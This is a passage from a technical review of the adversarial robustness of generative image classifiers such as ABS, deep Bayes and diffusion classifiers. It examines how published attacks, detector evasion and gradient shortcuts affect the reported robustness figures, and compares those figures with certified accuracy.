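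*Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) shows that even a perfect density can mislead, because it depends on how the data are represented. Suppose that every brightness $x$ between 0 and 1 is equally probable. If we record $u = x^2$ instead, the density becomes $1/(2\sqrt{u})$, which is 5 for a brightness of 0.1 and 0.56 for a brightness of 0.9. The images are the same, but the dark ones now look nine times as probable as the bright ones.

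These results undermine the hope that a generative classifier can recognize inputs on which it should not be trusted. They do not directly concern the choice of label. If the log-likelihood of a house number is 3,300 bits too high under every class, the excess cancels in Bayes' formula. The change of representation also cancels, because it multiplies every class density by the same factor.

Better models do not reliably fix detection. In tests on celebrity faces, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found no strong association between how well flows of different sizes modelled the faces and how well they rejected CIFAR-10 images. It also reports that a diffusion transformer, a newer kind of model, can fail catastrophically. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, restored the expected order by adding more noise to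 inputs less similar to stored training images. This worked even when the flow received only meaningless noise in place of the image, so in that version the information about content must come from the similarity measure.

### Which cause explains the gap?

Fetaya and colleagues blame the training objective. Their experiments partly support this, since adding a classification loss greatly raised accuracy. Chen and colleagues also found that their diffusion classifier did worst with the weights derived from the likelihood bound. But the flows that failed under attack had already been trained with a heavy classification loss, so correcting the objective in this way is not enough. Fetaya and colleagues also tried latent distributions that tolerate outliers better and a loss that allows for mislabelled points, among other remedies, with little effect.

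Kirichenko and colleagues disagree with the diagnosis, arguing that the architecture matters more than maximum likelihood, because many different models reach the same likelihood and the architecture determines which of them training finds. They improved detection by narrowing the networks inside the coupling layers, without changing the objective. However, they also found that a flow could separate two datasets when they trained it explicitly to do so. The architecture can therefore make the distinction under a different objective, so their results show that both the architecture and the objective matter.

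Maximum-likelihood training works much better on some data other than raw pixels, which is further evidence against blaming the objective alone. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) trained flows by maximum likelihood on 47 tabular datasets and compared them with 13 other detectors. The flows had the best average score and rarely failed badly at detecting foreign data when the other detectors succeeded. They also did well on image features extracted by other networks, reaching 95% on features from CIFAR-10. The researchers attribute this to fewer dimensions and weaker correlations between neighbouring values. Their criterion for failure is lenient, because it excludes cases where most other methods fail too, and they tested detection rather than classification.

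Variation unrelated to the class could explain both sets of results. Likelihood weights every bit equally, so the more of an image's content the label leaves unexplained, the less of the model's capacity goes to modeling the class. The results for digits on photographic backgrounds support this explanation for interpolations, but not yet for attacks.

ABS compares images by Euclidean distance, which may explain why it failed on photographs, but flows also failed, and they do not compare images pixel by pixel. Euclidean distance also defines which changes the attacker may make. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) analyses a simple setting in which vulnerability is exactly the mismatch between the geometry of the data and the geometry of the permitted changes. If Euclidean distance is a poor guide to what people consider similar, a small change by that measure can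 alter many features that help a model predict the class. That would make discriminative classifiers vulnerable as well, so the mismatch can't explain a weakness specific to class models.

A more general argument blames high-dimensional latent spaces. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a smooth generator turns normally distributed codes of $d$ numbers into images, and that a change of length 1 in the code changes the image by at most $L$. If no class contains more than half of the images, then for any classifier whatsoever the share of images that a change of length $\eta$ can push into another class is at least

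$$1-\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\,e^{-\eta^2/2L^2}.$$

For $\eta = 2L$ this is 83%. The reason is the same as in the example with the shells. In high dimensions, most points lie close to any boundary that divides the space into large parts. A typical code has length $\sqrt{d}$. If the images are about as long as their codes and $L$ is 1, a change of length 2 is 71% of a typical image's length for ABS, whose codes have eight numbers, but only 3.6% for a flow whose codes have 3,072.

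This would explain why digits are easier, but the argument holds only if a single smooth generator produces all classes. ABS and many other class models have a separate generator for each class, so the classes can lie far apart. Fawzi and colleagues also point out that small changes would fool human vision too if their assumptions held for natural images. So if people are in fact robust, natural images do not come from a smooth generator with many dimensions.

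Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, extended the argument to separate generators by estimating the limits on robustness for generated images based on MNIST and ImageNet. The best robust networks were still far below those limits, so geometry alone did not explain their failures. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) used actual CIFAR-10 images and estimated that the limit on robust accuracy is above 93.7% for L-infinity changes of 8/255. It concluded that this geometric effect is not an important cause of vulnerability. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) obtained lower limits by accounting for the fact that classifiers tend to err on images whose labels people also find uncertain. *Are adversarial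 examples inevitable?* (2018) cautions that nobody can know the exact limits for real images, because nobody knows their exact distribution.

For Fetaya's flows, however, one can rule out the geometry of the images as the cause of failure without knowing the limits. The modified Boundary Attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image within an L2 distance of 0.13. Chen and colleagues later certified a smoothed diffusion classifier as correct on 82.2% of CIFAR-10 images for every change up to an L2 distance of 0.25. The geometry of the images therefore cannot force a classifier to fail on all of them within 0.13, so the cause must lie in the flows or their training.

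### An experiment to separate the causes

Attacking the digits on photographic backgrounds would be a good start, but a busy background can make the digit harder to recognize, so the data could still cause a loss of robustness. Placing each digit next to an unrelated photograph would avoid this problem. A classifier could ignore the photograph, and an attacker's changes to it would then have no effect. The best possible robustness would therefore be the same as for the digit alone, so if class models became easier to fool when the photographs were added, data geometry could not be the cause.

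Researchers could then change one factor at a time. If the objective is the problem, giving the photograph's pixels less weight in the loss should restore robustness. If pixel distance is the cause, an ABS-style classifier should recover when it uses a better measure of similarity. Shortening the latent codes would test the argument about high dimensions, as long as the shorter codes described the digits equally well. Replacing the coupling layers would test Kirichenko and colleagues' explanation.

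The attacks would have to target the difference between class scores, include both gradient-based and label-only methods, and use the same distance throughout. The control should be an ordinary discriminative network, which can learn to ignore the photograph. If it lost as much robustness as the class models, the explanation could not be specific to likelihood.

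## Did the robustness on MNIST survive stronger attacks?

Fetaya and colleagues doubt that likelihood can make a classifier of photographs robust, but even they thought generative classifiers could be robust on handwritten digits. Most of the evidence for digits came from researchers who tested their own models. Other researchers then attacked two of the autoencoder classifiers. They broke the one by Li, Bradshaw and Sharma. They found smaller adversarial changes for ABS than the Latent Descent attack had, but did not break it.

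### A classifier that samples its codes

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma call their approach *deep Bayes*. It uses variational autoencoders, as ABS does, but the label can enter the model at different points. They compared several ways of splitting the joint probability of image $x$, label $y$ and latent code $z$ into factors. Four of these are generative:

| Name | Joint probability |
|---|---|
| GFY | $p(y)\,p(z\vert y)\,p(x\vert z,y)$ |
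| GBY | $p(y)\,p(z\vert y)\,p(x\vert z)$ |
| GFZ | $p(z)\,p(y\vert z)\,p(x\vert z,y)$ |
| GBZ | $p(z)\,p(y\vert z)\,p(x\vert z)$ |

In GFY, as in ABS, the label comes first, and both the code and the image depend on it. In GBZ, the code comes first and produces the image and the label separately, so the image decoder does not take the label as input. GBZ was the most robust of the four.

To score a candidate label, GBZ gives the image and the label to an encoder and draws ten codes from the distribution $q(z|x,y)$ that the encoder proposes. Each code $z_k$ gets a score with four terms:

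$$s_k = \log p(x|z_k) + \log p(y|z_k) + \log p(z_k) - \log q(z_k|x,y).$$

The first term measures how well the code reproduces the image. The second measures how confidently another decoder reads the candidate label from the code. The last two correct for the fact that the codes come from the encoder and not from the prior. The label's final score is

$$\ell_y = \log\Big(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} e^{s_k}\Big),$$

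an estimate of $\log p(x,y)$. Ten codes per class are far cheaper than the 8,000 codes and 50 optimization steps of ABS, and Li and colleagues present this as an advantage. The saving brings back the encoder at test time, which Schott and colleagues had discarded because an attacker can fool it.

Li's team added three detectors. The first rejects an image if its likelihood $p(x)$ is too low, and the second if the joint likelihood of the image and its predicted label is too low. The third, the KL detector, compares the image's class probabilities with the average for training images of the predicted class. Suppose images labelled 3 get on average 98% for 3 and 2% for 5. An image with 97% and 3% has a KL divergence of 0.002 from that average, while one that has barely crossed the boundary, with 51% and 49%, has a divergence of 0.58. The KL detector therefore catches attacks that stop at the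 boundary. It flagged over 95% of Carlini–Wagner attacks on MNIST.

The researchers tested the pixel-based classifiers on only two classes of photographs, airplanes and frogs. To handle all ten classes of CIFAR-10, they gave the generative classifier the internal features of VGG16, an ordinary trained network, instead of pixels. The combination classified about 90% of unaltered images correctly and withstood L-infinity attacks far better than VGG16 alone.

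### Checks that missed the problem

The table gives GBZ's accuracy under the L-infinity attacks that Li and colleagues ran. The momentum attack is a version of PGD that follows a running average of recent gradients. In the substitute attacks, the attacker trains an ordinary network to imitate the classifier, generates adversarial images for that network and tries them on the classifier.

| Attack | MNIST, limit 0.3 | Airplanes and frogs, limit 0.1 |
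|---|---|---|
| PGD, white-box | 31% | 66% |
| Momentum, white-box | 5% | 38% |
| PGD, substitute trained on probabilities | 51% | 77% |
| Momentum, substitute trained on probabilities | 41% | 76% |
| PGD, substitute trained on labels | 67% | 79% |
| Momentum, substitute trained on labels | 60% | 78% |

The white-box attacks were always stronger than the substitute attacks. They were also stronger than SPSA, which estimates gradients from the classifier's outputs and left GBZ with 79% accuracy on MNIST. Li and colleagues concluded that gradient masking was unlikely to explain the robustness.

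Their own results already limited the claim of robustness on MNIST. At a distance of 0.3, the momentum attack left GBZ with 5% accuracy, and PGD left GFY, the version built like ABS, with 6%. They could still claim that fooling generative classifiers takes larger changes than fooling discriminative ones, and that the detectors catch those changes. The large gap between PGD and the momentum attack also suggested that noisy gradients may have weakened PGD. GBZ computes its scores from randomly drawn codes, and the momentum attack averages gradients over steps, which helps most when individual gradients are noisy.

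### The term that decided the label

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the trained GBZ models for MNIST and CIFAR-10 together with the KL detector, which had performed best. They allowed L-infinity changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Using more PGD steps and more sampled codes barely helped the attack. They then tried random changes with many restarts, and after a few thousand trials the accuracy on MNIST fell below 50%.

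When the team submitted the same unaltered digit several times, the classifier got it wrong 5% to 10% of the time, so the random changes themselves were not the cause. An attacker could resubmit an image until the classifier made a mistake. With a 5% chance of error on each attempt, 100 attempts would produce at least one error 99.4% of the time. An error rate this high is hard to reconcile with the accuracy above 98% that Li and colleagues reported for unaltered digits.

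Judging by the formula for $\ell_y$, the noise comes from which codes the encoder happens to draw. If one of the ten codes scores −50 and the other nine score −60, the average gives the label a score of −52.3, because the best code dominates it. If the encoder doesn't draw that code, the label scores −60, and a drop of almost eight nats is easily enough to change the predicted label. Drawing more codes reduces the problem but makes the classifier slower.

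In one of the original checks, SPSA did worse than PGD, but this was poor evidence against gradient masking. SPSA had left the accuracy at 79%, while blind guessing brought it below 50%, partly by exploiting chance errors.

To find changes that worked reliably, Tramèr's team compared the four terms of the score for the right label and for the others. Only the label term, $\log p(y|z)$, differed much. For example, if the right label gets −90.0 for reconstruction and −0.1 for the label term, and a wrong label gets −90.3 and −9.0, the right label leads by 9.2 nats, and 8.9 of them come from the label term.

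GBZ's structure makes this unsurprising. Its image decoder doesn't take the label as input, so it can reconstruct a digit about equally well from the codes proposed for either label. The reconstruction therefore hardly affects which label GBZ chooses. Although GBZ is formally a generative model, the choice depends mainly on the network that predicts a label from the code, which works much like an ordinary discriminative classifier.

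The team then ran PGD on the label term alone. They averaged the gradient over 100 codes while generating each adversarial image, then tested the image on the normal classifier, which uses ten codes. Accuracy fell below 5% on both datasets. Although the attack was not designed to evade the KL detector, the detector flagged only 20% of the attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10.

### Fooling the detector as well

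Minimizing the KL divergence directly was slow and failed. Tramèr and colleagues had more success with a *feature adversary*, an altered image that produces the same internal values as an unaltered image of another class. When they matched the output of the label decoder, 99% of the attacks on CIFAR-10 fooled both the classifier and the detector.

They then noticed an easier way. The CIFAR-10 classifier sees an image only through its VGG features $\Phi(x)$, so they picked an unaltered image $x_t$ of another class and minimized

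$$\lVert \Phi(x') - \Phi(x_t)\rVert^2.$$

The feature-matching attack succeeded every time. It did not need the generative model, because VGG16 is undefended and small changes to the pixels can move its features almost anywhere. If the features match closely enough, any likelihood computed from them will also look normal, so the two likelihood detectors should fail too, although Tramèr's team did not test them.

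On MNIST, each adversarial image fooled the classifier and the detector 90% of the time. The team suspected that the other 10% came from the classifier's own randomness, so they fixed the random seed, which did not affect accuracy on ordinary digits. Every attack then succeeded. The attack raised the loss in the label term and stopped at the first image that also passed the detector. As the classifier moves from uncertain to extremely confident in the wrong label, that label's probability passes through the range that is normal for real digits, where the KL detector does not flag the image.

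Li and colleagues had tried attacking the classifier and detector together. This lowered the detection rate but raised the classifier's accuracy, so they inferred that an attacker could not break both at once. Tramèr's team later showed that this was wrong for GBZ with the KL detector, at the distances tested. They did not test L2 attacks, the pixel-based classifier for airplanes and frogs, or the likelihood detectors on MNIST. The likelihood detectors are the least promising of these, because Fetaya and colleagues had already evaded a similar one on CIFAR-10 with an attack designed for it.

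### Why the same attack does not work on ABS

Tramèr and colleagues, including Wieland Brendel, who had helped design ABS, left testing their attacks on ABS as an exercise for the reader. ABS has none of the specific weaknesses those attacks exploit. It has no network that predicts a label from the code, so the label has to come from reconstruction. It also doesn't use features from an undefended network. Its only randomness is in the starting points of its searches, and different random seeds gave almost the same average robustness bound.

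One can still use the general strategy of finding the part of the defense that decides the label and attacking it directly. For ABS, that part is the difference between two squared distances, and Latent Descent targets only one of those distances.

Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020), in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, attacked a version of ABS. Their *inversion attack* differentiates through the gradient steps that search for the best code. Differentiating the whole search would take too much computation, and the gradient might vanish. They therefore run the search to the end, take five steps backwards from the code it found, and then take five steps forwards again. Only the five forward steps enter the gradient. For example, if a defense has a one-number code and each search step moves it halfway towards the pixel value $x$, the final code equals $x$ and its true derivative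 is 1. Differentiating five steps from a fixed start gives $1 - 0.5^5$, or 0.97. The attack uses the five-step gradient to look for the smallest change that puts a wrong class ahead. It runs once from the original image and once from an image the generative model can produce, and keeps the better result.

The new gradient matters a lot for Defense-GAN, whose final classifier receives only the reconstructed picture. When its code had eight numbers, the inversion attack needed half the average change that an older method did. The new gradient should add little against ABS, because the simple gradient from two reconstructions is already exact if the search has found the best code. Chen, Xie and Zhu gave both attacks the same objective, so their improvement on ABS probably comes from the second starting point, or from searches that stop short of the best code.

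### How much closer the new attack came

The table compares the results of Chen, Xie and Zhu with those of Schott and colleagues. Chen, Xie and Zhu measured brightness from −1 to 1, which doubles every L2 distance, so the table shows half their reported figures. "Best attack" means the inversion attack in their tests and all attacks combined in the tests by Schott and colleagues.

| Test | Numbers in the code | Latent Descent | Best attack |
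|---|---|---|---|
| Original ABS, ten digits, median | 8 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Retrained ABS, 3 against 5, mean | 8 | 3.08 | 2.43 |
| Retrained ABS, 3 against 5, mean | 16 | 2.83 | 2.07 |
| Retrained ABS, 3 against 5, mean | 32 | 2.67 | 1.95 |

The figures 2.43 and 2.3 aren't directly comparable, because Chen, Xie and Zhu trained their own networks and attacked 100 images in a task with only two digits. With only one wrong class available, the attacker has fewer ways to succeed, which makes the distances longer. Their images were also 32 pixels wide instead of 28, which lengthened the distances by another 14% if they enlarged the digits instead of adding a border.

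The comparison within each row is fairer. With codes of eight numbers, the inversion attack needed changes 21% smaller than Latent Descent. In the original tests, the best of all the attacks already needed changes 15% smaller than Latent Descent. If the 21% also held for the original model, its median distance would fall from 2.3 to about 2.1. This is only a rough estimate, but it doesn't suggest a collapse like that of deep Bayes.

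Two other results are less favourable to ABS. Chen, Xie and Zhu judged its robustness comparable to that of adversarial training, whereas Schott and colleagues had claimed a large lead under L2. That lead was over a network trained against L-infinity rather than L2 changes, which may explain part of it. Fooling Defense-GAN also took larger changes than fooling ABS in the same two-digit task, 2.88 against 2.43 with codes of eight numbers. Unless the inversion attack works less well on Defense-GAN, comparing class models directly had no advantage here over cleaning the image first. Schott and colleagues had argued that it would.

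### Decoders that draw the wrong digit

ABS became less robust as its codes grew longer. Chen, Xie and Zhu examined the decoders' reconstructions of adversarial images and found that the decoder trained on 3s could not reproduce a 5 well from a code of eight numbers, but could from a code of 32. They describe this as "holes" in the space of codes, places from which a decoder produces images unlike its training data. The Berkeley thesis *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification* calls the same problem out-of-domain reconstruction.

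The result bears out what the guaranteed distance for ABS already implied, that a more powerful generative model can make the classifier weaker.

Chen, Xie and Zhu tried to close the holes by penalizing codes that were rare among those of the training images, but this did not significantly improve robustness. Some of the harmful codes must therefore be ordinary, so a stronger penalty on rare codes will not remove them. They suggest choosing the length of the code more carefully or forcing it to use only a few of its numbers at a time, but they did not test either idea.

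Chen, Xie and Zhu say that their attack also applies to a related defense by Ghosh, Losalka and Black (2019), but the experiments they describe are on Defense-GAN and ABS. The related defense uses a single autoencoder for all classes and arranges the codes in clusters, one for each class. The label is the cluster to which the best code most probably belongs. An attacker can therefore change the label by moving the code across the border between two clusters, without having to make a rival picture fit the image better, as ABS requires. The label depends on the image entirely through the search for the best code, so a gradient through that search should help the attacker as much as it did against Defense-GAN.

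### When a classifier should change its answer

The L0 results for ABS raise a different problem. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing 25 pixels of an MNIST digit was enough to make people read it as another digit. Binary ABS had a median L0 distance of 36 pixels. If changing 25 pixels makes people read a 3 as an 8, a classifier that agrees with people must change its answer too. If the attacks needed 36 pixels on such a digit, that isn't evidence of robustness, because either the attacks missed smaller changes or the classifier kept labeling the image a 3 after it had become an 8.

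*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) tests for this second kind of error. The researchers altered MNIST digits under L0 and L-infinity limits to change their true class, and had 40 people label the results. They checked how often ABS, Binary ABS and several other classifiers agreed with the people on images whose label had changed. Robust accuracy misses such errors because it counts a prediction as correct if it matches the original label.

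Their comparison includes a network adversarially trained against L2 changes of up to 2. This is the network that ABS needs to outperform under L2.

### What would settle the question for ABS

A decisive test would attack the trained model that Schott and colleagues released, using all ten digits and at least a thousand images. The attacker should follow the gradient of the difference between the scores for the correct digit and a wrong one, which takes almost no extra computation once the two reconstructions are known. Hundreds of these steps could take no more computation than one of Schott and colleagues' numerical gradients. The attack should target each of the nine wrong digits in turn and start from several places, including images generated by the wrong digit's decoder.

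Binary ABS allows an even simpler attack, because every pixel it compares is either 0 or 1. Turning a black pixel white reduces the correct class's lead in squared distance by twice the amount by which the rival decoder's predicted brightness exceeds the correct decoder's. If the rival predicts 0.9 and the correct decoder 0.1, the lead shrinks by 1.6. Turning a white pixel black has the opposite effect. An L0 attacker can rank all 784 pixels by how much flipping each one would reduce the lead, then flip the best ones first. While the decoders' reconstructions stay fixed, no other choice needs fewer pixels, apart from a small correction for the multipliers that Binary ABS applies to its scores. An L-infinity attacker can flip every pixel that is within reach of the rounding threshold and would reduce the lead. The model then searches for reconstructions that fit the altered image, so the attacker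 has to repeat the ranking after each search. The Pointwise Attack, which produced the L0 result, starts from random noise and uses none of this information.

The test should also repeat the search with many more steps on every image that fools the classifier. If the longer search gives the right label, the attack exploited the 50-step search and not the class models. The image would still count as an error for ABS as published, but a defender could fix it with more computation.

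Longer searches would also check the guaranteed distance, which assumes that ABS finds each decoder's best picture. Each code has eight numbers, so trying ten values for each number gives 100 million codes per class, which is large but feasible for a sample of images. A proof would also require a limit on how much a decoder's picture can change between neighbouring codes.

The claim that ABS is robust under L2 would hold if, under equally careful attacks, ABS still classified clearly more digits correctly at a distance of 1.5 than the L2-trained network did. In the original tests, ABS classified 80% correctly at that distance. For L0, the comparison should use only altered digits that people still read as the original class.

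## Are diffusion classifiers robust or only hard to attack?

Two classifiers built from diffusion models performed very differently when attacked on photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues attacked their own classifier on CIFAR-10, and it mislabelled every image. Chen and colleagues reported 75.67% accuracy for their Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC) under the same L-infinity limit. RDC scores labels by a different method, which could make it more robust. It also changes each image before classifying it, which could undo an attack or could only stop the attacker from finding one that works.

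### The classifier that failed on every image

ABS has a separate model for each class. On CIFAR-10, each model gets only a tenth of the training images, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that this made training unstable and caused considerable overfitting. They instead trained one network for all ten classes and gave it the class label as an extra input.

Their classifier does not average denoising errors. A diffusion model usually turns an image into noise through random steps, but it also defines a smooth path from image to noise with no randomness at all. An ordinary differential equation describes the path:

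$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x(t), t, y),$$

where the trained network determines $f$. The likelihood of the starting image is then

$$\log p(x|y) = \log p_T(x(T)) + \int_0^T \nabla\cdot f(x(t),t,y)\,dt.$$

The first term is the log-density of the endpoint under a normal distribution. The divergence $\nabla\cdot f$ measures how fast neighbouring paths spread apart. This is the continuous change-of-variables formula, so the classifier is in effect a normalizing flow with a denoising network inside it.

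If an image has a single pixel of value 2 and $f = -0.5x$ for two units of time, the pixel moves to $2e^{-1}$, or 0.74, where the standard normal log-density is −1.19. The divergence is −0.5 along the whole path, which adds −0.5 × 2 = −1, so the log-likelihood is −2.19.

For a CIFAR-10 image, the divergence is the sum of 3,072 derivatives, which are the diagonal entries of a large matrix $J$. Computing them all at every point of the path would take too long, so the classifier estimates the sum by drawing random vectors $v$ and averaging $v^\top J v$, whose expected value is the sum. For example, if $J$ has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), its diagonal adds up to 5. The vector (1, 1) gives 10 and (1, −1) gives 0, which average to 5. Zimmermann and colleagues averaged 30 draws when they measured accuracy and likelihood, and 10 during the attack.

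The classifier reached 95.04% accuracy at 3.11 bits per dimension. On images with ordinary damage such as blur and snow, its accuracy fell to 76.24%, compared with 74.42% for a discriminative network, but this advantage came entirely from images with added noise. Without those, it scored 75.71% and the discriminative network 80.21%. Blurring an image lowered the classifier's accuracy while raising the image's likelihood.

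The team attacked the whole classifier with PGD. They computed gradients through the differential equation using the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards along the path instead of storing every step. These gradients are estimates, because they depend on the solver's precision and the random draws. The team checked them by changing the input slightly and measuring how the likelihood changed. One forward and backward pass took about 90 minutes on a graphics card, so they tested only 216 images.

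Accuracy was 0% both for L-infinity changes of up to 8/255 and for L2 changes of up to 0.5. The small sample hardly affects this result, because if more than 1.4% of images could withstand the attack, the probability of 216 failures in a row would be below 5%. Chance errors don't explain the result either, since accuracy on unaltered images was almost the same with ten draws as with thirty.

The two figures in the same table's reference row seem to be swapped. The row gives an adversarially trained network by Rebuffi and colleagues 82.32% under L-infinity and 66.56% under L2. Chen and colleagues tested two networks of the same size from the same group and found 63.28% under L-infinity for one and 81.05% under L2 for the other. The figures in the row probably also come from two networks, because each network Chen's team tested did that well only against the kind of change used in its training.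 The mistake does not affect the 0% results.

Zimmermann and colleagues also tested whether their model gives high likelihoods to mixtures of two photographs, a flaw Fetaya's team had found in flows. They measured the likelihood at 24 points between the two images in each of 500 pairs. The mixtures were less likely than the photographs, which rules out this flaw as the cause of the failure.

### Where the two classifiers differ

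The plain diffusion classifier that Chen and colleagues tested, which is RDC without the preliminary step, helps to separate the possible causes.

| | Zimmermann and colleagues | Plain diffusion classifier | RDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for a label | Likelihood along one path | Denoising error, averaged over noise levels | Denoising error, averaged over noise levels |
| Change to the image before scoring | None | None | Five gradient steps with random noise |
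| Gradients used in the attack | Estimated through the whole classifier | Computed directly | Shortcut that skips the five steps |
| Attack | PGD, 216 images | AutoAttack, 512 images | AutoAttack, 512 images |
| Accuracy, L-infinity 8/255 | 0% | 35.94% | 75.67% |
| Accuracy, L2 0.5 | 0% | 76.95% | 82.03% |

Under L2, most of the difference is present even without RDC's preliminary step. Attackers can use the plain classifier's gradients, so its robustness is more likely to be real. The way it scores labels could plausibly explain that robustness for two reasons.

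One reason is that an average over noisy copies cannot change abruptly. The path that Zimmermann's team used starts from the image, and nothing limits how far a small change to the image can move the endpoint. The other reason is that a denoising error that weights all noise levels equally depends more on the coarse shapes that remain visible through heavy noise, while a likelihood depends on every fine detail.

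Training on denoising alone does not make a classifier robust. HybViT, another model in the comparison by Chen and colleagues, learns the image distribution with a diffusion model but predicts the label with an ordinary classifier in the same network. Its accuracy was 95.90% on unaltered images and 0% under both kinds of attack.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the score, because the classifiers also differ in their trained networks and in the attacks used against them. Computing both scores from one network and attacking each would show whether the score accounts for the difference.

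The L-infinity result depends far more on the preliminary step. In the slower version of RDC, which evaluates each label separately, the step raised accuracy from 35.94% to 73.24% when it averaged over all noise levels, and to 80.07% when it used one random level at a time. Randomness accounts for only about seven of the 44 points. The rest could be real robustness, since the step can move each pixel by up to 8/255, the same limit the attacker has, so a perfect search would restore the original image. It could also come from the shortcut in the attack.

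### Why a shortcut can work for one step and fail for five

Write $J_n$ for the derivative of the search's $n$th step and $\hat{x}$ for the image that the search produces. By the chain rule, the gradient that an attacker needs is

$$\nabla_x L = J_1^\top J_2^\top J_3^\top J_4^\top J_5^\top\, \nabla_{\hat{x}} L.$$

The shortcut replaces every $J_n$ with the identity, as though the search returned the image unchanged. Chen and colleagues justified it with a one-step version of RDC, in which exact gradients did barely better than the shortcut.

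But errors in the shortcut can compound. Suppose that two directions matter equally to the label, and that each step preserves any change in the first direction and halves any change in the second. The shortcut gives the gradient (1, 1). For one step, the true gradient is (1, 0.5) and the cosine similarity is 0.95, so the shortcut works well. For five steps, the true gradient is (1, 0.03) and the similarity falls to 0.73. An attacker would then put much of the permitted change into a direction that the search almost erases.

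The measurements of gradient noise don't settle whether diffusion classifiers are robust or only hard to attack. The team found that RDC's gradients were far more consistent than those of DiffPure, a purification defense that adds noise to an image and then removes it. But they could not compute exact gradients for the five-step search, so the consistent gradients must have been approximations. Averaging these over several runs removes noise but doesn't correct the approximation error.

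Their own results for DiffPure suggest how much a shortcut can matter. DiffPure kept 53.52% accuracy in a test that followed the same default setup as for RDC, but only 44.53% with exact gradients, averaged over ten runs. The same nine-point drop would take RDC from 75.67% to about 67%, below the best adversarially trained network in their comparison. Nobody has measured the drop for RDC, which could be smaller because DiffPure runs through about a hundred steps and is much noisier.

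### What re-tests of similar defenses found

As of October 2026, nobody outside Chen's team appears to have published an attack on RDC. One reason may be that RDC takes several hundred times as much computation per image as the purification method in *ADBM* (2024). The closest evidence comes from other defenses that use diffusion models.

In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) added noise to images, ran them through a fixed diffusion model and trained a small classifier on the model's internal features. They reported that one version kept 46% accuracy under AutoAttack. When Huang and colleagues attacked the same version with gradients averaged over its random noise, its accuracy fell to 17.3%.

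The original results already gave reason for doubt, because the same classifier kept only 33.4% accuracy under APGD, one of the attacks that AutoAttack includes. AutoAttack should be at least as strong as each of its attacks, so the noise had probably interfered with the evaluation. The re-test concerns an ordinary classifier on top of diffusion features, which doesn't compare denoising errors across labels. It provides little evidence about the plain diffusion classifier, whose gradients are steady, but it shows that a good AutoAttack score is weak evidence that a randomized defense is robust.

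Several teams re-tested diffusion purification and found it less robust than earlier tests had suggested. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) computed exact gradients through the whole process, averaged them over the noise, and found DiffPure and a related defense weaker than their designers had claimed. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion defenses, and one in which PGD with averaged gradients worked better.

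DiffPure's designers, like Zimmermann and colleagues, had used the adjoint method to compute gradients. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) points out that these gradients are approximate. A failed attack was therefore weak evidence that DiffPure was robust, but the approximation doesn't affect the result for Zimmermann's classifier, because the attack on it succeeded.

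*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) isolated the effect of randomness by fixing the random seed of a purification defense, so that the attacker faced the same function that would later classify the image. Accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet.

The lower figures measure robust accuracy when the attacker knows the noise, not in normal use. A defender can draw fresh noise for every image, and a change that fools the classifier under one draw may fail under the next. Still, about two thirds of the measured robustness on CIFAR-10 disappeared once the attacker knew the noise. The remaining 23.7% is evidence that removing noise gives some real protection.

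Randomness can also make a defense look worse than it is. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a purification defense with only nine diffusion steps and estimated its worst-case accuracy at 14.1% after 100 iterations. The attack took two days on two powerful graphics cards. The paper also notes that such a defense sometimes misclassifies images that it normally gets right. If it erred by chance on 2% of attempts and an image counted as lost after a single error, only 13% of images would survive 100 attempts even without an attack. A fair test has to classify each finished adversarial image several times and compare its error rate with that of the unaltered image.

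### Other diffusion classifiers, tested by their designers

Some later papers report high robustness for diffusion classifiers based on weak tests. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) built a classifier from the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion and reported 79.52% accuracy under L-infinity changes of up to 0.05 and 81.18% under L2 changes of up to 0.05.

These figures are suspiciously close. For a CIFAR-10-sized image, the L-infinity limit allows an L2 distance of 2.8, about 55 times the L2 limit. The attack gained almost nothing from this much larger limit, so it probably wasn't working. The researchers appear to have generated the adversarial images in advance, so the attack may never have followed the diffusion classifier's gradients.

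*Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) reports that its classifier withstands attacks much better than discriminative ones. The researchers gave Square, an attack that tries random changes and keeps those that help, only 50 tries per image. They also used a gradient attack within an L2 distance of 0.5, but withstanding a single standard gradient attack is weak evidence that a classifier with random noise is robust.

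*Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) tested its defense more thoroughly. It cut the diffusion process to four steps, which reduced computation enough to test the classifier on the entire test set. Most tests of diffusion defenses use a random subset of the images, according to the paper. The attack used 200 steps of PGD and averaged each gradient over 20 random runs.

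### What the certificates guarantee

Certified accuracy avoids the problem of weak attacks because, as *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) explains, it is a lower bound on accuracy under every possible attack.

The smoothed diffusion classifier from Chen's team is provably correct on 70.7% of CIFAR-10 images for every L2 change of up to 0.5. Attacks at that distance fooled Zimmermann's classifier on every image, but Chen's result shows that this failure is not inherent in classifiers built from diffusion models. The guarantee does not extend to RDC or to L-infinity changes of 8/255.

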